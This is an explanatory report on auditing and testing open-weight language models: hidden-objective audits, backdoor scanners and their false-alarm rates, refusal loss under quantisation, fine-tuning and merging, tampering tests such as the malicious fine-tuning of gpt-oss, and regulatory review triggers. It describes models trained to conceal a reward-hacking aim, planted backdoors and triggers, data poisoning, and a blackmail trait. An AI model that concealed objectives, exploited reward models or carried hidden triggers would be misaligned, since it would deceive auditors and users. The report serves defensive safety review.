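### Auditing with training data and questions

If an auditor has no trusted original to compare the model with, they have to investigate the model itself. In the best-known trial of such an audit, *Auditing language models for hidden objectives*, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues at Anthropic (2025) gave a language model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it.

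The objective concerned reward models, which are programs that score a model's answers during training in place of human judges. Marks and colleagues first trained their model on invented documents about errors that reward models supposedly make, such as preferring recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained it to exploit some of these errors. It also exploited others that appeared only in the documents, which suggests it had learned a general aim of doing whatever it believed reward models would score highly. The researchers also trained it not to reveal this aim.

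None of the four teams knew the objective at the start. The three that could examine the model's weights and search its training data all found it. The fourth could only query the model through an API and did not find it.

This is good evidence that wider access helps, but it doesn't show which part of the access mattered most, because the only team with less access had neither the weights nor the data. Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually has the weights but not the data, and the trial included no team in that position.

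The successful teams combined several techniques. One was to train a sparse autoencoder, which, like a crosscoder, breaks activations down into features but works on a single model. An auditor who sees a feature for reward models become active during a request for a recipe has reason to investigate. Searching the training data for the same subject could then turn up the invented documents. Marks and colleagues later studied eight techniques, already knowing what the hidden behaviour was. In one, they had the model write the user's side of a conversation. The model was more likely to reveal the hidden behaviour there, because its training had mainly taught it to conceal it when answering as the assistant.

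These methods do not require a clean original. But all four teams examined the same model, and it did contain hidden behaviour, so the trial does not provide a false-alarm rate. It was also an Anthropic model whose parameter count is not public.

Marks and colleagues made the problem easier in one respect by including training documents that described the errors the model would learn to exploit. If a developer accidentally rewarded a model for flattery, nobody would have written a document explaining it. A search of the training data can also miss a deliberate backdoor. In *Diluting Poisoned Fine-Tuning Data Can Strengthen Its Effect*, Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues (2026) showed in small models that poisoned data that has little effect on its own can create a backdoor when combined with clean data, so checking each dataset separately is not enough.

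*AuditBench* (2026), a later benchmark by Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, allows a broader comparison of tools. It contains 56 models built from the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3. Each has one of 14 planted behaviours, such as deferring to users too readily or secretly opposing AI regulation, and does not confess when asked about it directly. An AI agent audited the models using different sets of tools.

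Some tools that produced useful evidence on their own did little to help the agent reach the right answer. The agent may not have used them, or may have missed which part of their output mattered. The most effective tools had another model write a wide variety of prompts for the model under investigation. Tools for examining that model's internals helped in some cases, but the agent did best with tools that needed only the model's answers.

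The conditions differed from those of the four-team trial, whose result this seems to contradict. In that trial, human experts had access to the training data as well as the weights, while here an AI agent had to choose among tools. *AuditBench* is evidence that a view inside the model helps an auditor only if the auditor can interpret it. It provides little evidence about triggers that a prompt-writing model would be unlikely to guess.

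### False alarms

*Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs* (Tanveer, 2026) describes a scanner that can work without a clean original model for comparison. It looks for unusual weights and possible trigger tokens, and examines what the model writes in response. Tanveer, who works at Microsoft, tested it on 22 files, five of which contained backdoors he had planted. The wider study includes models from 124 million to 31.3 billion parameters.

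| Files | Labelled "backdoored" | Labelled "suspicious" | Cleared |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 with a backdoor | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| 17 clean | 0 | 17 | 0 |

The false-alarm rate depends on whether a reviewer counts the middle label, "suspicious", as an alarm. If only "backdoored" counts, the scanner raised no false alarms but missed one of the five backdoors. If "suspicious" counts too, it caught all five but raised a false alarm for every clean file. The scanner never cleared a file, so its results can help a reviewer choose which files to investigate first but can't support a decision to accept one. Tanveer draws much the same conclusion.

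Khilar's method can also detect whether a model has any backdoor, by checking whether its highest z exceeds the highest value seen in clean models. In its original form, the method flagged two of six clean models because their fine-tuning had used a lower learning rate (the step size η in the training formula) than that of the clean models used to set the threshold. After Khilar rescaled the weight differences to a common size, the method flagged none of the six and still caught every backdoored model in that test.

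Six clean models are too few to establish a low false-alarm rate. Even if the true rate were 39 per cent, six tests would have a 5 per cent chance of producing no false alarms. To rule out a rate above 5 per cent with the same confidence, a researcher would need to test about 60 clean models without a false alarm. Khilar also devised the rescaling in response to these failures, so a new set of clean models would be a fairer test.

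Even a false-positive rate of 5 per cent could be a serious problem for anyone who screens models in large numbers. *Ghost Hunt*, by Harabor, Ye and colleagues, reports that more than 9,000 models on Hugging Face have "abliterated" in their names, which means that someone has altered the weights to remove refusals. Anyone making such a change could add a backdoor at the same time. As an invented example, suppose that nine of 9,000 models contain a backdoor, and that a scanner catches eight of them but wrongly flags 5 per cent of the clean models. It would flag about 458 models, of which about 450 would be clean.

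The same scanner's alarm is more likely to be correct when a reviewer is checking a single file and already has a specific reason to suspect it. If the chance of a backdoor was already 50 per cent, perhaps because ten neurons differ from the signed original and nobody can explain why, an alarm would raise it to about 95 per cent. A false-alarm rate is therefore hard to interpret without some idea of how common backdoors are among the files under review.

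The clean models in a test should also resemble the ones a reviewer will inspect. An untouched base model is too easy a comparison, because almost any fine-tuned model will look different from it. The controls that Petrowitsch and colleagues trained are much harder to tell apart from the backdoored models. A vendor who quotes a detection rate should be able to say how its tool performed on similar controls.

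### From planted cases to real ones

Planted behaviours may be unusually easy to find. Minder and colleagues suspect that the traces they found come from training a model for too long on too narrow a set of examples. When they mixed ordinary pretraining text into the fine-tuning data, most of the traces disappeared. They warn that narrowly fine-tuned models may be poor stand-ins for commercial chat models, which are trained on large and varied data. *AuditBench* supports this concern, because its models were easier to audit if they had learned their behaviour from invented documents than if they had learned it from examples of the behaviour.

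A method that works for one use may not work for another, either. The probes that worked so well on Anthropic's own backdoored models rely on a direction in the activations derived from a few general questions. Harabor and colleagues used the same questions to build a direction for 16 other backdoored models with up to 8 billion parameters, and tried to switch off the backdoors by pushing the activations along it. This worked no better than pushing in random directions. A direction built from the trigger worked better, but a reviewer wouldn't normally know the trigger. The experiment shows only that a direction that detects a behaviour need not control it, not that the probes would have failed to detect these backdoors.

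Shone and Dunlap also examined 23 public models that other developers had tried to make forget dangerous knowledge about cyberattacks, a process called unlearning. On the standard test of 1,987 multiple-choice questions, the models' accuracy had fallen towards the level of guessing. As Infobae's *Anthropic halló que 14 de 23 modelos de IA conservan conocimiento* (2026) describes, Shone and Dunlap then compared the probabilities that each model gave to the full text of the possible answers. In 14 of the 23 models, the correct answer still had the highest probability for most of the questions that the original model had got right.

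Comparing neurons helped to explain this. In the models that did best on the standard test, certain neurons were 20 to 100 times more active on cybersecurity text than before, but stayed weakly active on other text. Cybersecurity text set them off much as a trigger sets off a backdoor, and they added noise that disrupted the answer without removing the knowledge. In some of the models, restoring a small group of altered neurons brought the lost answers back, while restoring randomly chosen neurons had almost no effect.

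Shone and Dunlap made this finding in other people's models, and it is useful to a reviewer whose supplier claims to have removed a dangerous ability. Their search was easier than looking for an unknown backdoor, because they knew which subject to look for, had a test for it and could compare the models with their originals. The measurement doesn't show whether any of the 14 models could help someone carry out an attack.

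In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) of Google DeepMind studied three traits that nobody had planted in a version of Gemini, including confusion about the date and a willingness to blackmail someone in a highly contrived test. They compared Gemini's training process with that of the open model Olmo, rather than comparing weights. They attribute the confusion and the blackmail largely to the "teacher" model that wrote Gemini's example answers. For some small sets of prompts, replacing the teacher's answers with another model's removed the traits, but deleting the prompts did not.

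A reviewer who searched that training data for examples of blackmail might therefore find none, or might delete those present and see no improvement. Engels and Nanda got further because they could change the training data, retrain and measure the result, which someone with only the finished weights cannot do. They also knew which traits they wanted to explain.

There is no public case of a deliberate backdoor in a widely used open model, so nobody can check these methods against one. A reviewer can still reasonably act on a positive result once the suspected trigger has produced the behaviour in an isolated test. If the scan finds nothing, the report should record the method, the reference model and the model sizes on which researchers have tested the method. It should also give the method's false-alarm and miss rates, or state that nobody has measured them.

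## Testing the model in the form in which it will run

A scan can point to a suspicious phrase or neuron, but the reviewer has to run the model to learn what it does. Test results apply to the whole system that produced them, and a checkpoint is only one part of that system. The hospital that fine-tuned a model on medical notes also chooses its precision, the software and processors that run it, the system prompt (standing instructions included before every conversation), the tools the model can use, and the filters that screen its inputs and outputs. A model that declines to discuss a patient when tested without a system prompt or tools might behave differently with a system prompt to help all staff and access to medical records.

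The reviewer should therefore test the same combination that the hospital will run, and record every setting so that someone else can rebuild it. Even identical weights can behave differently on different hardware, as the security company CertiK showed in *Weight2Shell* (2026) using files with matching hashes.

It also helps to repeat the tests with the filters switched off. If 1 per cent of harmful requests succeed with the filters on and 30 per cent with them off, the hospital is relying on the filters to stop nearly all the harmful requests that the model would otherwise answer, and a fault in them would be serious.

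### Lower precision

Companies often test the original model and then run a 4-bit copy, in which each parameter takes one of sixteen values. They usually check that the copy still gives good answers. *Quality Is Not a Safety Proxy Under Quantization* (Kadadekar, 2026) examines whether that check is enough, using 51 combinations of model and precision built from six models with up to about 7 billion parameters. In nine combinations, answer quality improved or stayed within two percentage points of the original, while refusals of harmful requests fell by at least ten points.

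The table shows five of the nine. AWQ and GPTQ are common methods of 4-bit quantisation. The quality score, BERTScore, measures how close an answer is to a reference answer.

| Model | Method | Change in quality (points) | Change in refusals (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 1B | GPTQ | +8.5 | −68.2 |
| Llama 3.2 1B | AWQ | +8.3 | −61.8 |
| Phi-2 | GPTQ | +3.2 | −55.5 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | AWQ | −0.8 | −22.7 |
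| Mistral 7B | GPTQ | −0.3 | −12.3 |

A company that tested safety only when quality had dropped would have approved all five. The size of the losses depends on how refusals are counted. By a judge model's labels, the largest change in the study was 57 points. By the same labels, Q4_K_M, another popular format, changed refusals by less than 3 points in all six models.

A 4-bit copy can also refuse more than the original. Kaya (2026), in *Is 4-Bit Quantization More Than Noise to a Chat Model's Safety Behaviour?*, tested three chat models with 3 to 4 billion parameters. On 400 jailbreak prompts, written to get round a model's refusals, Llama-3.2-3B did what the prompt asked 45.0 per cent of the time at its original precision and 34.8 per cent at 4 bits. The 4-bit copy also refused more harmless requests written in the style of a jailbreak, so the lower rate doesn't show that it is better at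 recognising harm.

Qwen2.5-3B changed in the opposite direction in a different test, in which Kaya supplied the first eight tokens of a compliant reply and let the model continue. According to a judge model, the original produced harmful content 18.0 per cent of the time and the 4-bit copy 24.2 per cent. The increase was 19.4 points by Kaya's own labels, with a wide margin of error (6 to 33 points). The third model showed no significant change in either test.

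Kaya tested whether any disturbance of that size would cause these shifts by adding random errors as large as the real rounding errors. Individual random versions moved the results by up to several points, but their average effect was close to zero. Reversing the sign of the real errors reversed the shift, and scaling them changed behaviour roughly in proportion. The effect therefore comes from the particular pattern of rounding in one file. Two copies with the same number of bits per parameter can behave differently, so it is not enough for a review to say that it tested "a 4-bit version".

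In *Jagged Robustness* (2026), 4-bit precision raised the rates of both deceptive answers and compliance with unsafe requests, while performance on clear, explicit instructions stayed high.

Software can also reduce precision without changing the weight file, by rounding the cache in which a running model keeps its calculations for earlier tokens. A hash of the weights would not reveal this. *Alignment Collapse Under KV Cache Quantization* (2026) sets out a test for it, which tracks whether the model's response to each of 1,894 prompts changes from refusal to compliance. These changes need to be compared with a baseline, because Kaya's 8-bit copies had almost the same overall rates as the originals, yet the judge's label changed on 3 to 10 per cent of prompts, in both directions. One changed answer is therefore weak evidence that quantisation made a model less safe.

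### Harmless fine-tuning

In *SafeTune*, Seth, Sadhu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned four models on up to five kinds of harmless data and measured their average refusal rate across seven sets of harmful requests. The rate fell in 15 of the 16 resulting checkpoints. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Model | Maths | Code | General instructions | Medical | Legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
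| Llama-3.1-8B | −2.8 | −29.2 | −39.9 | −23.8 | −28.4 |
| Llama-3.2-3B | −5.6 | −64.5 | −44.2 | −15.7 | −35.9 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.0 | −22.9 | −26.4 | – | – |
| Qwen3-4B | −4.6 | −0.3 | −31.1 | – | – |

Training on code barely affected Qwen3-4B but removed most of Llama-3.2-3B's refusals, so a reviewer can't predict the damage from the subject of the training data. The small effect of training on maths may not be general either. *RefusalGuard* (2026) reports that fine-tuning on GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, substantially reduced safety in two models, one of them Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct.

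The choice of test can matter as much as the choice of data. After medical fine-tuning, Llama-3.1-8B refused 79.5 per cent of the requests in HarmBench but only 22.1 per cent of those in AdvBench. A reviewer who ran only HarmBench would have approved a checkpoint that they would have rejected after running AdvBench.

Seth and colleagues also fine-tuned a model on 1,035 loan decisions to assess credit risk. Its refusal rate on general harmful requests fell only from 91.5 to 87.5 per cent. But it refused none of the prompts designed to make it break fair-lending rules, and 96 per cent of its answers to them gave reasons based on characteristics such as sex or religion. Before the fine-tuning, it had refused only 8.3 per cent of those prompts and given such reasons in 66.7 per cent of its answers. Comparing the two versions would reveal the decline, but a bank also needs a minimum standard,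 since the original would have been unfit for the job as well.

Models that people share online show smaller average losses. In *Safety Direction Adapter*, Han and Takahashi (2026) compared eight public relatives of Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct with that model and found that their safety scores averaged 4.9 points lower. One of the eight is the base model, which had no safety training. Without it, the average loss is about 3.1 points, and one of the remaining seven scored 6.2 points higher than the Instruct model. The publisher of another had deliberately removed its refusals, yet it scored only 1.9 points lower. Either the removal had little effect or the tests barely detected it, which is a reason to be cautious about the average.

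### Merging

Merging combines two or more fine-tuned models into one without further training. If two models come from the same base, the simplest method averages their parameters:

W(merged) = W(base) + ½ΔW₁ + ½ΔW₂

ΔW₁ and ΔW₂ are the changes that each round of fine-tuning made to the base. The merged model includes each change at half strength, so it may lose behaviour that either parent had.

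In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging* (2026), Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues merged two versions of Gemma-3-1B-IT, a small Google model, one trained to refuse harmful requests and the other to sort medical prompts into four levels of harm. Before merging, the first refused 88 per cent of jailbreak prompts, and the second chose the right level 77 per cent of the time. With four different merging methods, the merged models refused 81 to 85 per cent of jailbreak prompts, but none sorted more than 12.9 per cent of the medical prompts correctly, which is worse than guessing.

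Choudhary and colleagues attribute this to the size of the changes. In every layer, the refusal training had changed the weights four to five times as much as the classification training had. It had also used about 29 times as many examples, so they repeated the experiment with equal numbers of examples. Three of the four methods still scored 10.5 per cent or less on classification. The fourth reached 20 per cent, but its refusals fell to 29 per cent.

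This result shows that a merged model can pass a refusal test after losing a safety skill that its parent had. It covers only one pair of skills in one small model, so it doesn't show what merging usually does. Even if both parents test well, a safety review still has to test the merged model on everything the deployment depends on.

People also merge a safety-trained model with its own base. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) reports that this lowered scores on a test of toxic language towards the base model's level, while scores on a test of hazardous knowledge stayed about the same. The paper argues that such a merge adds no new risk to the public because the base model is already available. That argument may reassure a regulator worried about attackers, but it doesn't help a company that expected the merged model to behave as well as the safety-trained one.

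### What a run without failures proves

Suppose the hospital sends its finished system 3,000 test prompts and finds no harmful answers. If the true failure rate is p and the tests are independent, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which that chance falls to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)³⁰⁰⁰ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3 / 3,000 = 0.1 per cent

A failure rate above 0.1 per cent would have produced at least one failure more than 95 per cent of the time. But a rate of 0.1 per cent still means 1,000 failures in a million requests. To show with the same confidence that the rate is no higher than one in a million, the hospital would need about 3 million tests without a failure.

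The calculation assumes that the prompts are independent. If the hospital wrote 30 questions and reworded each one 100 times, the results may provide little more evidence than 30 independent tests, which give a bound of about 9.5 per cent. The calculation also assumes that every failure is noticed. In Kaya's forced-reply test of Qwen2.5-3B, the judge model labelled an estimated 21.1 per cent of replies harmful, while Kaya labelled 38.3 per cent harmful. If the hospital's judge caught only 55 per cent of failures, the bound would rise from 0.1 to about 0.18 per cent.

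Because models choose their words partly at random, the reviewer should use the same randomness setting as the deployed system and ask each question several times. Fine-tuning is also partly random. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) examined 150 fine-tuned checkpoints and found that safety scores differed between models trained with the same data and settings but different random seeds. If the hospital repeats its fine-tuning, it therefore needs to test the new model, even if it deliberately changes nothing.

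A change between versions is easier to measure if both answer the same prompts. On 67 of Kaya's 400 jailbreak prompts, the response from Llama's 4-bit copy got a different label from the original model's. The copy stopped complying with 54 prompts and started complying with 13, a net fall of 41 prompts, or about 10 percentage points. If quantisation had no overall effect, the changes should split about evenly, and a split this uneven would occur by chance less than once in a million times.

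None of these bounds covers inputs unlike the ones tested. Suppose an attacker has planted a backdoor that responds to three specific tokens in a row. With a vocabulary of 150,000 tokens, the number of possible sequences is

150,000³ ≈ 3.4 quadrillion

A random prompt of 1,000 tokens contains about 1,000 such sequences, so 3,000 of these prompts would contain about 3 million. The chance that one of them is the trigger is roughly one in a billion. An attacker who knows the trigger needs only one request. The hospital's bound of 0.1 per cent could be correct for its ordinary patients and staff even if the backdoor worked every time the trigger appeared. Random testing won't find a trigger of this kind, although a search of the weights may suggest phrases to try.

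### Testing what others could make of the model

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can change them, so the developer can't control the form in which the model runs as a company can on its own servers. Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026) argue in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* that tests of an open-weight model should therefore include tampering. The testers modify a copy as an attacker might, then measure what it will do and how capable it is. They can fine-tune it on harmful examples, remove or edit some of its parameters, alter its activations as it runs, merge it with another model or quantise it.

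Testers can't easily know when they have tried hard enough to break a model's safeguards. Casper and colleagues point out that a safeguard can withstand one kind of tampering and fail against another, and that results depend on details such as the learning rate and the choice of training examples. Nobody can try every combination, and an untried attack might succeed where others failed, so the results give only a lower bound on what an attacker could achieve.

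Developers of tamper-resistant training methods often report that their models withstand fine-tuning on thousands or tens of thousands of harmful examples. When other researchers attacked such models, the best defences lasted only several hundred training steps. Even a model that resisted thousands of steps might delay an attacker by only a few minutes and cost them only tens of dollars. A useful report therefore states whether the testers broke a safeguard and how much time, money and data they needed to do it.

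There is no agreed way to do this. Some testers count effort in tokens, others in training steps or computing power, so their results are hard to compare. Casper and colleagues also ask how anyone could run such tests on the thousands of modified models already online, since every attack on every model takes computing time.

### OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss

In the best-known example, from August 2025, OpenAI tried to make gpt-oss as dangerous as it could in biology and cybersecurity before publishing it. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the experiment. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) explains that a rigorous assessment has to cover the changes a malicious group could feasibly make.

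Wallace and colleagues imagined an attacker with skilled staff and millions of dollars' worth of computing time, but unable to train a comparable model from scratch. They used reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and a program rewards the attempts that succeed. Rewarding answers to unsafe requests reduced refusals to nearly zero, and the model kept its general ability. For biology, they then trained it to use a web browser and to find errors in laboratory protocols, among other tasks. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 hacking puzzles.

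They compared the results with those of three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with those of o3, a proprietary model that OpenAI had rated below "High" in both fields. A "High" rating in biology means that a model could give novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats.

In biology, the modified gpt-oss scored one point higher than o3 on one of OpenAI's four tests and lower on the other three. On four more tests run with SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, it did about as well as o3 and 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1-0528 with a browser. It scored below o3 on every cybersecurity test, and none of the models completed any simulated network attack without hints. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group concluded that gpt-oss-120b did not reach High in either field. Wallace and colleagues judged that the release might add slightly to the biological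 abilities of open-weight models but would not advance them substantially.

Testing only the released version can mislead. On a set of questions about creating biological threats, the released model scored zero because it refused to answer. After the extra training, it scored above OpenAI's baseline for human experts. In cybersecurity, the training achieved little because the released model had no refusals to remove on the test tasks.

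Wallace and colleagues didn't give the rival open-weight models the same malicious training, so they probably overestimated how much gpt-oss added to what attackers already had. But their training sets were fairly small and their tools were simple, so a determined attacker might get more out of the model than they did. They also tested a near-final checkpoint instead of the one OpenAI released, though they report that the two had similar capabilities.

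Wallace and colleagues acknowledge that comparing each new open-weight model with existing ones can also miss a gradual increase in risk. If each model is only slightly more capable than the last, every release can look acceptable while the series reaches a dangerous level. They used some of the strongest models of mid-2025 for comparison, so their result is not evidence about the models developers release now.

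Few developers had published anything similar by October 2025. Casper and colleagues read the documentation of ten of the most downloaded model families released that year, including Qwen3, DeepSeek-R1, Gemma 3 and Phi-4, and found a report of tampering tests only for gpt-oss. Other developers may have run tests without reporting them. Most of the other nine families came out before gpt-oss, so the survey is better evidence of what was normal before OpenAI's study than of whether anyone followed its example.

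### Which tests need the weights

A reviewer does not need the weights to test a model with harmful requests, jailbreaks and harmless requests that sound dangerous, or to test an agent with its real tools. A bank that buys access to a proprietary model should run these tests through the service, since that is what it will use. The statistics are the same whether or not the reviewer has the weights.

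Comparing a model with its quantised or merged copies is much easier with the weights, because the tester can hold every other setting constant. The tester can also always supply the start of a downloaded model's reply, as Kaya did, but can do this through a service only if the provider allows it.

Deliberately modifying a model normally requires its weights. Researchers have also weakened safeguards through the fine-tuning services that some providers offer, but the provider can screen the training data and reject harmful examples. If an attack fails there, it may be because of the provider's screening, which would give no protection if someone stole the weights.

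## Deciding whether a change may be deployed

Whether a changed model can go into service depends on its intended use as well as its test results. A three-point drop in refusals might be acceptable in a model that sorts invoices but not in one that advises the public about medicines. Someone has to judge how much change is acceptable for each use, and it is best to set those limits before the results arrive, when nobody yet has a reason to move them.

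### What a review needs

No single law or standard sets out how to review a high-stakes change, one that could cause serious harm if the reviewer misjudged its effect on safety. The closest guidance in Europe is the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which developers can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety chapter covers models with "systemic risk". According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the Act presumes that a model has systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations (FLOP), or single steps of arithmetic.

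The table lists six requirements for a review and the source of each. Requirements marked "Inference" are based on the evidence about how models change, not on a rule or a published proposal.

| Requirement | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| A rule for which changes get a review | Law for some products; published proposal for frontier open-weight models; inference for other models |
| A stated claim about the change's effect | US law for medical devices with an authorised change plan; inference for other models |
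| Evidence for the claim | EU law for models with systemic risk; inference for other models |
| A reviewer who did not make the change and can stop it | Voluntary EU code for the division of responsibilities; inference for the power to stop |
| A record | EU law for many developers of general-purpose models; inference for everyone else |
| A way back | Published proposal; inference that someone should test it in advance |

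The claim has to be specific enough that a test could show it to be false. "The update improves the model" is too vague. A hospital could claim that the new version picks the right billing code at least as often as the old one, and that its refusal rate on the harmful requests in four named test sets is at most 2 percentage points lower. The claim should cover refusals because fine-tuning a model for one task often makes it worse in other ways.

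The claim also needs a fixed point of comparison. If the hospital compares each update only with the one before, ten updates could each lower the refusal rate by 1.5 percentage points and pass. The refusal rate would then be 15 points lower than that of the version the reviewer first approved. The hospital can prevent this by also comparing every update with that version.

The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that Measure 8.1 of the Code requires developers to assign four responsibilities: risk oversight, risk ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. Measure 8.2 requires them to give the people responsible enough staff, money, information and computing power. Without processors to rerun the tests, a reviewer can only read the results that the team behind the change chose to supply. But a company could assign all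 four responsibilities and still let that team overrule the reviewer. The team usually wants its change deployed, so the reviewer needs the power to stop it.

The record should contain the hashes of both versions, the claim, the test settings, all the results, including the bad ones, the name of the person who decided, and what would change the decision. EU law requires developers of general-purpose models to keep technical documentation, but it exempts those who release a model under a free and open-source licence, unless the model has systemic risk. A company that downloads an open-source model may therefore be using one whose publisher never had to write any.

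To be able to reverse a change, a company that runs its own copy needs to keep the old checkpoint with its tokenizer, configuration and filters, and to practise switching back. Restoring the old model does not undo what the new one did. If an agent deleted a colleague's backups, they are still gone, and if the model sent wrong codes to an insurer, someone has to correct each claim. A developer cannot take back published weights. Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has had the power to make a developer recall a general-purpose model from the market, but a recall does not remove copies that people have already downloaded.

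A reviewer can only stop what their own organisation controls. In *Responsibility follows control*, Dries Buytaert, the founder of the open-source publishing system Drupal, argues that each party is responsible for what it controls. The developer controls training and release, the site that distributes the weights controls provenance and file checks, and the company that builds a product controls what data and tools the model can reach, as well as human approval, logs and rollback. On this view, the hospital cannot blame a model's publisher for the hospital's own decision to give the model access to every patient's record, and the publisher cannot expect the hospital to find a backdoor that the publisher could have prevented.

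### Which changes set off a review

Existing rules use quite different triggers.

| Rule | Who it applies to | What sets it off | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU guidelines on general-purpose models | Companies that modify another developer's model | Modification uses more than a third of the original training compute | Official interpretation, not binding |
| EU Code of Practice | Signatories with systemic-risk models | Material change in the model's abilities, tools or use | Voluntary |
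| EU AI Act's rule for older systems | Operators of high-risk systems already in use | Significant change in design | Law |
| FDA change plans | Makers of AI medical devices | Change that falls outside the authorised plan | Law |
| Tse and colleagues' framework | Developers of frontier open-weight models | Material change in training data, post-training, architecture, tools or form of release | Proposal |

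Under the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025), a company that modifies someone else's model becomes the legal "provider" of the result only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. The indicative test is whether the modification used more than a third of the computation used to train the original. The new provider's duties cover only the modification and include documenting the changes and the new training data. If the original had systemic risk, the Commission presumes that the modified model has it too, and the company must notify the Commission.

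This threshold does not apply to the original developer. The law firm Orrick's *Guidelines on the Scope of the Obligation for GPAI Models* (2025) explains that the guidelines count all of a developer's later work on its own model as part of that model's lifecycle, however much computation it takes.

For those developers, the Code's rules on Model Reports matter more. A Model Report is a developer's case to the EU's AI Office that a model's systemic risks are acceptable. The developer must update the report when something materially undermines that case, for example when further training or new tools change what the model can do. If the developer makes the change deliberately, it must finish the update before putting the changed model on the market.

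The Code also has a lighter route for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than one that has already passed the full assessment. A smaller or quantised model derived from an approved one could qualify. The developer has to show, among other things, that the model scores no higher on relevant capability tests and that no known difference between the two would increase the risk. This is reasonable for dangerous capabilities, which usually weaken when a model is compressed. It works less well for lost refusals, because capability tests do not measure them, or for hidden edits, because they are not known differences.

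The EU AI Act's requirements for high-risk AI in products such as medical devices will apply from 2 August 2028, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). Systems already on the market by then will come under those requirements only if their design changes significantly afterwards, so a company might put off a worthwhile safety improvement to keep an old system exempt.

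The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can authorise changes to a medical device before the maker carries them out. Under section 515C of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, the maker can submit a predetermined change control plan along with its device. The FDA's guidance recommends that the plan describe the intended modifications, the procedure for developing and testing them, and their likely benefits and risks. The maker therefore commits to its tests before it has seen the results. Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the maker can carry out those modifications without applying again. Any change outside the plan falls under the ordinary rules and may need a new application.

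A planned release triggers a government pre-release review. The United States has a voluntary programme of this kind, but MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government’s AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, writes that it apparently leaves out open-weight models. Reviewers can test these models with the safeguards removed, as OpenAI did with gpt-oss. This answers the argument for leaving them out, which is that testing a model with its safeguards on proves little if people can download it and strip them in minutes. MacCarthy replies instead that people can also remove safeguards from closed models, by fine-tuning them or training another model to imitate them. That reply is weaker because the provider of a closed model can screen the fine-tuning data and close accounts.

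Illinois SB 315 includes audit requirements. A developer planning a release should check the current text to see which developers it covers and when the requirements start, because an auditor who reports a fault after the weights are public is too late to prevent the release.

Apart from the compute threshold and the FDA's plans, these triggers depend on words such as "significant" and "material", and the team that made the change is usually the one interpreting them. An attacker who has altered a downloaded file will not report the change at all. A company can avoid the problem by logging every difference in the weights, tokenizer, configuration, precision, system prompt, tools and filters, and letting the reviewer decide how much testing each one needs.

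### Why a compute threshold misses small edits

The computation needed to train a language model is roughly

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Suppose that a developer trained a model with 8 billion parameters on 15 trillion tokens:

6 × (8 × 10⁹) × (15 × 10¹²) = 7.2 × 10²³ FLOP

The threshold is a third of that, or 2.4 × 10²³ FLOP. If the hospital fine-tunes the model on 100,000 patient notes of 1,000 tokens each, it uses about 4.8 × 10¹⁸ FLOP, one fifty-thousandth of the threshold. Yet in Seth and colleagues' experiments, fine-tuning runs of ordinary size removed most of a model's refusals.

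The ten-neuron edit would be even further below the threshold, at about one five-hundred-thousandth of it if an attacker ran 10 million tokens through the model to work out the new values. Quantisation usually takes almost no training compute, however much it changes the model's answers. Compute measures the amount of training, but the harm depends on what the model learned to do and what it can reach while doing it.

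In its guidelines, the European Commission (2025) uses the threshold to decide who has to take on a developer's legal duties, not whether a change may be deployed. It expects that anyone who uses that much computation will have changed the model significantly. This is a good reason to treat changes above the threshold as significant, but it gives little information about changes below it. The guidelines also call the threshold indicative, so a small edit could still meet the underlying legal test. The Commission's FAQ is less flexible, describing the cases in which a modifier becomes a provider as exceptional, "specifically" those above one third, although it adds that each case needs its own assessment.

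Companies that cannot find out or estimate the original figure use a fallback threshold of a third of 10²⁵ FLOP if the original model has systemic risk and a third of 10²³ if it does not. For the model in the example, the fallback is about 3.3 × 10²² FLOP, roughly a seventh of the real threshold, so a company without the original figure would face a stricter limit. Even that limit is thousands of times more than the compute the hospital used. The Commission acknowledges that few modifications may currently qualify and that its approach may change.

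*Stellungnahme Gutachten SG2506230035*, a consultation response in the German parliament's lobbying register, argues that capability evaluations are the best measure and quotes the EU's AI Office as calling compute an "imperfect proxy". Such evaluations would be better than compute at revealing a short but effective course of training, but they would miss the ten-neuron edit, which leaves the model's general abilities intact.

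### A wider margin where release cannot be undone

In November 2026, Concordia AI, a Chinese AI safety organisation, and Z.AI, which publishes open-weight models, proposed a procedure for deciding whether to release frontier models with open weights. Tse and colleagues argue that developers should leave a wider margin of safety for open-weight models than for proprietary ones.

Their reason is that a proprietary developer can still act after release. It can watch for abuse, limit how much each customer uses the model, close accounts and restore an earlier version, which reduces the risk if the developer has misjudged the model. If the hospital discovers a fault in its own model after five days, it can switch back and stop the harm that day. But if thousands of people have copied a model file, nobody can make them all stop using it by a given date.

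A published model also becomes available to everyone at once, from people who use it unmodified to groups with resources like those of its developer. A professional team can remove the safeguards and publish the result for people with no technical skill to download. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge a model by what a well-resourced group could get it to do by fine-tuning, even if the released version refuses to do it.

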